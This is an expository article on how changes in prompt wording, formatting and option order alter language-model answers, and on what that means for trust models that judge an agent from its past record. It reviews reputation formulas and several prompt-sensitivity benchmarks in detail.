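# How Changes of Prompt Wording and Format Shift Language-Model Behaviour, and What This Means for Trust Based on Past Interactions

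## How trust models use past behaviour, and where wording enters

Prompt sensitivity is how much a language model's behaviour varies when its prompt changes in wording but not in meaning. A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it piece by piece. When developers connect a model to tools such as a search engine, a payment system or a code editor, it can carry out tasks over many steps and is called an agent. Agents can also deal with one another, as when one orders goods or hands over work and the other has to deliver.

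Anyone who relies on another party needs to estimate how that party will act. Researchers on multi-agent systems studied this problem long before language models could act as agents, and they usually address it with a trust model, a rule that predicts an agent's future behaviour from evidence about its past behaviour. The agent deciding whether to rely on another is the trustor, the other agent is the trustee, and the outcomes of the trustee's past interactions are its record. When the trustee is a language model, its record comes from particular prompts. If rewording a request changes how the model acts, a good record with one wording may be poor evidence of how it will act with another.

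### Where the evidence comes from

*An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) treats trust as the trustor's subjective probability that the trustee will perform some action, judged before the trustor can check. Its model, FIRE, draws on four sources of evidence and is meant for open systems, where agents with different owners come and go and no central authority controls them.

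Direct experience comes from the trustor's own dealings with the trustee. Witness reports come from other agents' experience. The trustor asks agents it knows, and those with nothing to report refer it to others that might have relevant experience. Role-based rules need no record of past behaviour, because the trustor's owner writes them in advance. For example, a rule might be to expect complete honesty from any agent with the same owner. Certified references are ratings that the trustee collects from its past partners and shows on request, as a job applicant does with references.

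References are quick to gather. In a simulation with 100 providers and 500 consumers, consumers that relied on references did better after five interactions than those that relied on direct experience did after more than 100. But the trustee chooses which references to show, so Huynh and colleagues advise assuming that the references are too favourable. The operator of a language-model agent could skew this selection without hiding any failure a buyer would think to ask about, by collecting references under the wording that suits its agent best.

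Apart from the role-based rules, all of this evidence consists of ratings. A FIRE rating has five parts: the agent that gives it, the agent that receives it, the quality being rated (such as honesty), the interaction, and a value from −1 to +1. The trust value is a weighted mean of the ratings' values, with older ratings counting less. An owner can set the rate so that a rating from five days ago counts half as much as one from today. The rating does not record how the trustor worded its request.

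FIRE also gives each trust value a reliability, which rises with the total weight of the ratings and falls as the ratings vary more. It would therefore reflect some prompt sensitivity if the ratings came from several wordings. But twenty equal ratings under a single wording have no variation, so they get the highest possible score for consistency.

The designers did meet a related problem in their simulated world, where a provider's service gets worse with distance, so an honest witness in another place can give a rating that is wrong for the trustor. In an earlier paper, *FIRE*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004) report that consumers with FIRE gained about 40% more than consumers with SPORAS, an older system that pools all ratings alike. They credit the extra weight that FIRE puts on direct experience. Differences in wording could make a witness's rating misleading in the same way as distance,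 but a trustor can usually find out where a witness is and has no easy way to find out how it worded its prompts.

### The beta formula and its assumption

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, offer a simpler rule, which many later trust models share. Count the good outcomes, r, and the bad ones, s. Suppose that before any evidence every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Updating on the counts then gives a beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and its mean is the prediction:

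expected reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent with no record has an expected reliability of 1/2. Jøsang and Ismail's example, with seven good outcomes and one bad, gives 8/10. A supplier agent that has kept 18 delivery promises and broken 2 has an expected reliability of 19/22, or about 0.86. This is a little below the raw 0.90 because the formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The estimate is still loose, with 95% of the distribution between roughly 0.70 and 0.97. To combine records from different trustors, the model adds their counts. If one buyer saw 10 promises kept and 2 broken, and another saw 8 kept and none broken, the expected reliability is again 19/22.

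Adding up like this is legitimate only if all twenty promises are the same sort of event as the twenty-first. The technical term is exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence of outcomes does not change its probability. For a trust model, this means that past and future interactions are draws from the same unchanging process, with a single success probability that the trustor is trying to learn. It then makes no difference whether the two broken promises came first or last, which buyer asked, or how the buyer phrased the request.

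ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, in *HMM-based Trust Model*, regard this fixed probability as the major limitation of beta systems. They propose instead to describe the trustee with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves by chance between states that an observer cannot see directly. In one of their examples, the agent succeeds 95% of the time in a good state and 5% of the time in a bad one, and at each step it has a 10% chance of leaving the good state and a 12% chance of leaving the bad one. Over a long record the agent succeeds about 54% of the time, and the beta estimate settles there. That is far from the real chance of success at the next step, which is 86% if the agent was last in its good state and 16% if it was last in its bad one.

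An older way to handle changes in an agent over time is Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, which gives each outcome less weight as newer ones arrive. ElSalamouny and colleagues report that this helps only when such changes are very rare. It seems entirely unsuited to changes of wording, which need not reflect a lasting change in the agent. A new phrasing can appear in one message and be gone in the next, so discounting old evidence may take weight away from the interactions whose wording best matches the current prompt.

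*Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model* (2012) is a closer precedent. It added the context of each interaction to a model of this kind because most earlier ones considered only outcomes. A case from eBay shows why context matters. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting there for $135,805, two of whom had good ratings built up partly through honest sales. Wording could also be treated as context, though it is an unusual kind, since a change in wording that keeps the meaning the same should not affect behaviour.

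### From prompt to action

A prompt's wording and format can matter because a language model computes its output from the exact text it receives. The model receives that text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, along with punctuation and spacing. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The choice usually involves some chance, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token.

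*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes how a model's text output leads to actions. The model receives a context and writes a response, which may contain a tool call, such as a command to run a test. The software around the model carries out the call and appends the result, and the whole text so far becomes the context for the next step. Each step therefore depends on all the text before it, so one different token early on can lead to a different plan.

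Even an identical prompt can lead to different actions, which is called run-to-run variation. Setting the temperature to 0 does not reliably remove it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test with an open model, Qwen3-235B. At temperature 0, a thousand requests to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total. On an ordinary server, that order depends on how many other requests are coming in at the time. With software that fixed the order, all thousand answers were the same.

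Such small differences can grow over a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) ten times in each of several setups on 500 software-repair tasks. The share of tasks solved varied between identical runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Results on individual tasks varied far more than these totals. In one setup, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

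Deployed products can also give different results when the same question is repeated. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions ten times each to an unnamed documentation assistant. It found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions and every time for 50.9%. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Callers cannot always lower the sampling temperature to reduce this variation. According to LiteLLM's guide for programmers, *Claude Fable 5.1*, that model accepts only the default temperature.

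The beta formula suits a trustee that keeps its promise in nine runs out of ten under one fixed prompt, and more runs improve the estimate. But the estimate can mislead when the probability of success depends on the wording. Twenty interactions under one wording are evidence about the trustee's reliability under that wording. If the twenty-first request is worded differently, the trustor needs to estimate a different probability, and more runs under the old wording only make it more confident about the first one. The record's effective sample size, the number of independent observations it is equivalent to, may then be well below twenty.

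### Four ways to reword a prompt

A wording is one way of expressing a prompt. It can change in four ways, and the supplier agent can illustrate each.

| Change | What differs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Spacing, punctuation or layout, with the same words | Order: 40 chairs | Order - 40 chairs |
| Option order | The sequence of the choices | Ship today or ship Friday | Ship Friday or ship today |
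| Paraphrase | The words of the request | Will you send the chairs on the agreed day? | Are you going to ship the chairs on the day we agreed? |
| Instruction wording | The words of the agent's standing instructions | Keep your promises to buyers. | Honour the commitments you make to buyers. |

Rewording a standing instruction is strictly a kind of paraphrase, but it has its own row because the instruction affects every interaction the agent has, while a request affects only one.

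Whether a change preserves meaning is a judgement. The working test is whether a competent reader would have any reason to answer or act differently. This is easy to apply to format, since replacing a colon with a dash gives a reader no such reason. It is harder to apply to games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An experimenter can keep the payoffs the same and change the story from two companies setting prices to two friends splitting the cost of a trip. Friendship brings expectations of loyalty that a sensible person might act on, so a model that undercuts the company and cooperates with the friend may have understood the prompt perfectly well.

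Small edits to an instruction can also change its meaning. "Try to keep your promises to buyers" looks like a light edit of the version in the table, but it arguably allows the agent to fail.

The record misleads the trustor in all of these cases, whether or not the model is at fault, but the trustor's options differ. It can treat the two stories as different situations and keep one record for dealings between friends and another for dealings between firms. Keeping separate records for prompts with colons and prompts with dashes would be absurd, so the better hope there is a trustee that does not react to the difference.

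### Who sets the wording

The trustor writes only part of the prompt. The trustee's operator, the person or business that runs the agent, writes the standing instructions. The platform that serves the model formats the list of tools and the conversation history, and may add its own instructions.

These parts do not carry equal weight. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, requires the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. It gives the platform's instructions priority, then the developer's, then the user's. An operator normally writes as the developer. A trustor that sends a message to somebody else's agent usually has no more authority than a user, so it did not write the wording with the most authority and probably cannot see it.

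Platforms can change the prompt in ways that neither side would think of as rewording. Anthropic offers a trial feature for adding or removing tools mid-conversation. It also has a scheme called preserved thinking, which concerns how a model's earlier reasoning stays in the history. For Claude Opus 5.5, the scheme applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two operators using the same model with identical instructions may therefore be running it on different histories.

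An operator can also rewrite the agent's instructions overnight while the agent keeps its name and all twenty of its ratings. The trustor can do little about this except keep its own message constant, which at least removes one source of change. But a constant message does not make the whole prompt constant. If the supplier made all twenty promises in one long conversation, the prompt for each request included everything that came before it, so no two prompts were the same even though nobody had reworded anything.

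## Tests with known answers: spacing, typos and paraphrase

A trustor can rarely keep the whole prompt constant, so it needs some idea of how much a change of wording matters. This is easiest to measure with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The experimenter asks the same questions in different wordings and counts the correct answers, which requires no judgment about what good conduct would have been. Exam questions differ greatly from delivery promises, but if a stray colon can change a model's answer to a factual question, a trustor has little reason to assume that such changes don't affect the model's promises.

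### Early results on format and phrasing

In 2023, researchers normally reported a model's score under a single prompt format, assuming that formatting made little difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with a program called FormatSpread.

FormatSpread treats a prompt as a series of fields. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The program changes the separators, the spacing, the capitalisation of the labels and the numbering of any options (A, 1 or I), but not the words. A few rules exclude layouts that nobody would write.

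Testing every format on every question would take too many model runs, so the program takes a random sample of formats and looks for the best and the worst among them. It keeps a beta distribution for each format's accuracy and updates it on successes and failures, as the beta reputation formula does for a trustee. At each step it draws a random value from every distribution and runs more questions on the format with the highest draw, or the lowest when looking for the worst. The spread is the gap between the best and worst accuracy.

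Sclar and colleagues ran this test on 53 classification tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With ten formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread they report for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, released in 2023, was 76 points. Spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as more formats are tested. With 320 formats, the median was 17.1 points for the larger LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The largest spread for GPT-3.5 was 56 points.

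It was also hard to predict which formats would do well. If one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The 61% was for Falcon-7B and a version of the same model with extra training to follow instructions. The researchers also tested chains of three formats on a single model, with each format one small change away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of the chains, which is what chance would produce. A trustee's success under two formats is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed under a third that falls between them.

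Paraphrased instructions had similar effects. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) collected more than 175 rewordings of the instruction for a typical task and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average and raised that of the bigger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another.

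### Typos, padding and paraphrase in newer models

These models are several generations old, and better ones may no longer have the problem. The broadest recent test of this is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). Its October 2026 version covers two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Both commercial models date from 2025 and have newer successors.

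Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in four groups of ways:

- **Word-level damage:** typos, missing function words, split or merged words, and extra spaces.
- **Padding:** five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added text:** a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory restatement of the question.
- **Paraphrase:** a rewrite by another model, GPT-4o, that changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

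They counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question still contained the information needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of word-level damage and passed all but five (99.8%). Three human experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases. The failures included changes such as a split in the phrase "greater than", which can change the logic of a question. About 98% of the human ratings of the paraphrases were 4 or 5 out of 5.

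A question can pass this check and still be unpleasant to read. At the default setting, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo, far more than in ordinary careless typing. The typo results therefore apply to badly garbled text, which another AI agent would seldom write. For dealings between agents, the padding and paraphrase results are probably the better guide.

The main tests were six sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU (academic and professional subjects), ARC (school science) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst variant in each group. Each figure is an average over the six sets, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

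| Model | Word-level damage | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

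Damaging the words in a prompt lowered every model's score by a similar amount. Scores also fell after some changes that would not bother a person. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points when prompts contained runs of extra spaces, which a human reader would skip over, and 4.3 when they contained typos. Padding mostly affected the open models. Adding quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and Claude's by 1.9.

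Paraphrase did much less harm than typos. Seven of the eight models lost at most 1.2 points to it, and both Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on the paraphrases than on the originals. These results may understate the harm from people's own rewordings. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model's rewrite may standardise the language and so make a question easier for other models.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 5.7 points under paraphrase. This figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 when the six tests are resampled. GPT-5 also ran with its internal reasoning at the minimal setting, which many evaluators use to save money but which may well understate what the model can do.

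The effects can also add up. When the researchers applied two changes to MMLU questions, one after the other, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the result depended on which change came first.

A trustor choosing between suppliers may care more about how they rank than about their scores. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure excludes Claude and GPT-5 and counts any alteration, including two adjacent models swapping places. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, ranged from 0.63 for padding with line breaks to 0.91 for spaces around punctuation. For paraphrase it was between 0.84 and 0.89, so paraphrasing mostly preserved the order.

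Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more stable on questions damaged by typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Romanou and colleagues, who tested this on that model alone, found that the damage lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points without reasoning, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. Reasoning improved accuracy more than it improved stability, possibly because the damage also affects the reasoning. GPT-5, acting as a grader, gave lower marks to the reasoning on damaged questions.

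### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

A model's answers vary for an obvious reason, which is that some questions are harder than others. To separate this from the effect of wording, Romanou and colleagues score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance of the scores in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

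The variance between questions measures how much their average scores differ, with each average taken across all wordings of a question. The variance within a question measures how much its score changes from one wording to another. Brittleness is the within-question variance as a share of the total variance.

Suppose a test has two questions and four wordings of each. The model gets question A right every time and question B right twice. Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The two questions average 1 and 0.5, so the variance between questions is 0.0625. The variance is 0 within question A and 0.25 within question B, so the average variance within questions is 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

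By this measure, prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones, which also had less variance overall. Because the brittleness score measures a share of the variance rather than the total, a model that is nearly always right can get a high score from a few answers.

The within-question part also differs from between-wording variance, which measures how much a model's average behaviour changes with the wording. For example, a model might get only question A right under one wording of a two-question test, and only question B right under another. Its accuracy is 50% both times, so its between-wording variance is zero, but both answers flipped, so its brittleness score is 100%.

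The brittleness scores are upper bounds on the share due to wording, because the researchers ran each prompt only once. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time regardless of wording, and it is run once on each of many wordings, about a fifth of its answers will be wrong. The within-question variance is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the calculation attributes all of it to the prompt, although the wording had no effect.

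Running each wording several times would solve this, because the variance could then be split into parts due to the question, the wording and the run. Romanou and colleagues also derive this three-part split, but they assume that the variance between runs is close to zero. They ran Claude at temperature 0, and the Richard Feynman test showed that this setting does not guarantee near-zero variance.

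The score could also understate the effect of the alterations. It counts only changes between right and wrong, so a switch from one wrong answer to another is treated as no change. It also depends on which alterations are used, and a harsher set would raise every model's score. The "half of the variance" figure therefore applies only to these models under these alterations, and a trustor could not carry it over to a different mix of prompts.

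### Is the scoring to blame?

These findings all depend on sound scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark correct answers as wrong.

They have in mind log-likelihood scoring and rigid answer matching. In log-likelihood scoring, software computes the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable one as its choice, without the model writing an answer. In rigid answer matching, the model writes an answer and a program looks for a fixed pattern in it. Either method can go wrong when a prompt calls for an answer in another form. One of the study's templates tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so the probability it assigns to a bare "B" at that point may mean very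 little.

Hua and colleagues compared such scoring with a language model acting as judge. The judge sees the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply matches. They tested seven models, from LLaMA-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, under 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, rigid scoring put the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, anywhere between 25% and 90%. On a four-option test, 25% is what guessing would give, and it is hard to believe that a model which knows most of the answers starts guessing because the instructions have changed. With a judge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores. That is impossible with such a small deviation over 12 templates, and may be a misprint for 0.017.)

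The rankings also became steadier, though on some tests by less than the paper's main figures imply. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA. The paper's main figure for GPQA is 0.90, but that includes three commercial models scored by the judge, while the rigid score it is compared with covers only the open models.

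A lenient judge could hide real differences, so three students also marked 3,600 of the answers. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, except on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, where agreement was only moderate. Good scoring doesn't always require a judge. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

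The criticism damages the early results, because Sclar and colleagues scored most of their tests by ranking the probabilities of the options, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for many of theirs. In one of Sclar and colleagues' most striking examples, a stereotype classification task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83% under probability ranking. When they scored the same two formats by matching the start of the written answer, the format with colons was more accurate, at 61% against 33%. Formatting clearly affected the model in both cases, but it is hard to call either format better when the result depends on the scoring method.

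They had noticed part of the problem themselves. When a model did badly under exact matching, it had often failed to give any of the valid options. Hua and colleagues also tried a judge on an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the model's standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02. This counts against the idea that prompt sensitivity was real in 2023 and newer models have fixed it.

Log-likelihood scoring is also sensitive to how the options are phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) therefore scores each option by its most favourable paraphrase. In tests on four open models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, paraphrasing only the correct option raised scores by 5 to 9 points, which suggests that some errors under standard scoring come from the phrasing of the right answer.

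Brittlebench is also exposed to this problem, though less so. Its models wrote out their answers, and a program read the chosen option from an answer tag. A reply without a readable tag could not earn credit. The study of step-by-step reasoning excluded questions where the program could not extract an answer, and there Claude lost 2.79 points to three kinds of damage. In the main results, it lost an average of about 5.1 points to the same three kinds. This gap makes it plausible that some of Claude's sensitivity was a failure to put its answer in the tag. But we can't use the gap to work out how many replies were unreadable, because the two analyses may also weight the tests differently.

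Other failures in Brittlebench are unrelated to scoring. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level damage to the prompts cut the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 48% to 2%. The models tended to copy the broken words into their code, and code with a space in the middle of a variable name does not run, even if the approach is sound.

Even failures caused by rigid scoring may matter to a trustor if a program reads the replies. A person would take a supplier's "Friday works for us" and "CONFIRMED: FRIDAY" as the same promise, but a program that looks for the word "CONFIRMED" could miss the first reply, and the order would never go through.

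The argument of Hua and colleagues has a further limit. Their templates mostly change the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, while the question itself stays the same. Low variance across those templates is therefore weak evidence of how models behave when somebody rephrases the question.

### Did the meaning survive?

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) rephrased test questions and gave them to 23 models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a language model to write one version of the questions with synonyms and another with rearranged sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. On MMLU, the synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points and the rearrangements by 1.64.

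This appears to conflict with Brittlebench, where a change of vocabulary lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than a tenth of a point and Qwen3-32B's by less than half a point. Poor synonyms probably explain the difference. Kostić and colleagues print an example about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose theory is called the "hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, the correct option reads "Ladder of necessities", and another option, "Homeostatic regulation", has become "Equilibrium regulation", although Kostić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep technical terms. A competent reader would hesitate over the new version, because a technical term is a name and a synonym for it is often wrong. The paper reports no human check of whether the rewriting preserved the meaning.

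The pattern of losses fits this explanation. On MMLU, 19 of the 23 models lost between 7 and about 10 points, regardless of who made them. If the synonyms had spoiled roughly a tenth of the questions, most of the capable models would lose about that much, and models that had few answers right to begin with would lose less, as they did. Larger models may have dropped more on MMLU only because they had more correct answers to lose, although the paper treats their larger drops as a sign that scale can make models more fragile.

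Spoiled questions would also leave the rankings mostly unchanged. On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.98 between the original and synonym versions. This is compatible with the 63% in Brittlebench because the two figures count different things. Among 23 models there are 253 pairs, so a correlation of 0.98 means that two or three pairs changed order. By Brittlebench's standard, that ranking has changed as well. A buyer can ignore these changes when choosing between a very good model and a poor one, but probably should not rely on one wording when choosing between two close rivals.

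Rankings changed more on the other two tests. The correlations were between 0.87 and 0.93 on SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage, and AMEGA, where they answer clinical questions. On SQuAD, the synonyms moved GPT-4.1-nano from eighth place to twelfth. Average losses were smaller on these two tests, at about 3 points for either kind of change on SQuAD and about 1 point or less out of 50 on AMEGA.

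### Stable averages, unstable answers

The evidence so far suggests that when the scoring is fair and the paraphrases are good, a change of wording shifts a capable model's average score by a few points at most. The individual answers can still change a good deal even when the average stays steady.

The students' marks in Hua and colleagues' study show this. For each of six tests, the students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of questions, all 12 verdicts were the same, which the researchers present as evidence of stability. But the other 27% got at least one different verdict, and on GPQA 48% did. The check covered only Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the disagreement may come from ambiguous answers, which the students had to mark as wrong, and on MATH the templates also changed the worked examples.

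A standard deviation of about 0.005 is to be expected even if one answer in seven depends on the template, because changes from wrong to right nearly cancel changes from right to wrong over many questions. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of Gemma-2's questions got the same verdict under every template. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 questions, 860 answers never change and each of the other 140 is a fresh coin toss under every template. The number of right answers among those 140 would have a standard deviation of about 6. Accuracy on the whole test would then have a standard deviation of about 0.006, very close to the measured 0.005.

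Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the contrast directly by paraphrasing the questions themselves, letting 13 models answer freely, and accepting different ways of writing the same answer. The newest commercial model they tested was GPT-4.1, from 2025. Two automatic checks filtered the paraphrases, and people who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed 92% to 98% of the time that both versions asked the same thing.

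Average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points, but on up to 23% of the questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the paraphrases. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, the model got at least two different verdicts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy by majority verdict, for example, was only 2.3 points below its original score, but the verdict changed on 21.8% of the questions. SimpleQA answers were judged correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of the changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer.

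A few imperfect paraphrases could explain some of the average losses, but they probably don't explain why answers changed on a fifth of the questions, especially as many went from wrong to right.

In the same study, Faghih and colleagues measured GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA at about 16%. Most of the 88% agreement that the students found for the model on this benchmark therefore probably came from questions it got wrong however they were worded. A trustee that failed every time would also show perfect agreement across wordings.

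*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports larger figures. It tested eight open models on about 20 rewordings of each problem and used a model to judge the answers. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of a sample of school arithmetic problems in their original wording. It solved 38.2% under the original and every rewording, and 99.2% under at least one of them. The 38.2% reflects a very strict standard, because a single failure on any wording rules a problem out. An independent failure chance of about 4% on each of 20 rewordings would be enough to produce roughly that result. For a trustor about to send one reworded request, the 4% matters much more than the 38.2%.

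Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. Thakur and colleagues print one failure on a problem about the total thickness of four books. The reworded problem, as printed, is a string of questions that includes none of the measurements, and Phi-4 replied that it had insufficient information. That reply was correct if the full version also left out the measurements. A language model had approved the rewordings, and the researchers did not compare its judgements with people's. When they used other models to write, check and mark the problems, the share of problems on which a model lost a previously correct answer fell from 46% to about 35%. That share is still large, and under every set-up some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so bad rewordings seem unlikely to account for all the changes.

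A high score also doesn't show that a model's answers are stable. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) compared many versions of a prompt for Llama 3 70B on a task with medical records. Versions with similar accuracy differed widely in how often a paraphrase changed the model's answers, and some of the most accurate versions were among the least stable.

How this affects a trustee's record depends on whether the record covers many tasks or one. Suppose the supplier's twenty promises concerned twenty different orders, all requested in the same style. Its success rate is then an average over many tasks, and averages held up fairly well under clean paraphrase. If the same is true of promises, a buyer with a different style might expect a rate a few points lower. If the twenty promises instead concerned one standing order, placed each time in identical words,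 the record is closer to twenty runs of a single benchmark question under a single wording. The next buyer's paraphrase could then turn a reliable success into a reliable failure, yet the beta formula gives both records the same score.

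## Experiments on the order and description of options

Reversing a list of options is less likely to change a prompt's meaning than paraphrasing the prompt, because the wording of each option stays the same. Much of what agents do for people is also picking from lists of answers, tools, products or suppliers. An agent's record of choosing suppliers may reflect either the suppliers themselves or their positions in the list.

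### Position bias and label bias

The first option in a multiple-choice question is usually labelled A, so a model that answers A too often may favour the first position (position bias) or the letter A itself (label bias). Experimenters can separate the two by putting the labels in a different order. If the labels run B, D, A, C down the page, a model that favours the first position will tend to answer B, while a model that favours the letter A will still tend to answer A.

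In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models in an experiment that later work usually starts from. They first moved every correct answer to the same letter. On MMLU, LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best when the correct answer was always C (74.2%) and worst when it was always D (60.9%).

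They then changed the labels in two ways. One version shuffled the letters, so that no letter belonged to a fixed place. The other removed the letters, so the model had to answer with the text of its chosen option. To measure bias, they grouped the questions by the letter or place of the correct answer, calculated the model's accuracy on each group, and took the standard deviation of these accuracies. A model with no bias would score close to zero. On MMLU, GPT-3.5's standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary labels, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Shuffling the letters made little difference, while removing them eliminated most of the bias, as one would expect if the letters were the main cause.

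Position bias did not disappear in every model, though. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had considerable bias without letters, and two Llama 2 models had slightly more than before, perhaps because their two biases had been cancelling out. Without letters, Zheng and colleagues had to score the open models by comparing the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters, so part of the difference may come from the scoring. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the later literature and finds that the direction of the bias is still in dispute. Some researchers report a preference for the letter A that persists when the options are randomly ordered, and others report a preference for late options.

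A list of tools or suppliers normally has names in place of letters, so position bias is the bigger worry for agents.

### What the usual remedies change

Two common remedies are prior correction and aggregation. Prior correction estimates how strongly a model favours each option letter and divides that preference out of its probabilities. Zheng and colleagues' version, PriDe, makes the estimate from a small sample of the questions. Aggregation asks the same question with the options in more than one order and combines the answers. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, October 2026) compared the two remedies on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks and found that they do different things.

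Their argument starts from a rotation. Ask a four-option question four times, moving the options round so that each appears once at every letter. A model that sticks to one option gives the answers A, B, C and D once each, so it can't make the overall totals uneven. Only questions on which the model switches options can do that. It follows that

bias score = flip rate × positional skew

The bias score is the standard deviation, across the option letters, of each letter's share of all answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is the bias score calculated on those questions alone.

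Suppose that one model switches on 40% of questions, and that it answers A on 40% of those and each other letter on 20%. A second model switches on only 8% of questions but always answers A on those. Both models answer A 31% of the time overall and have a bias score of about 0.035, even though order affects five times as many questions for the first model.

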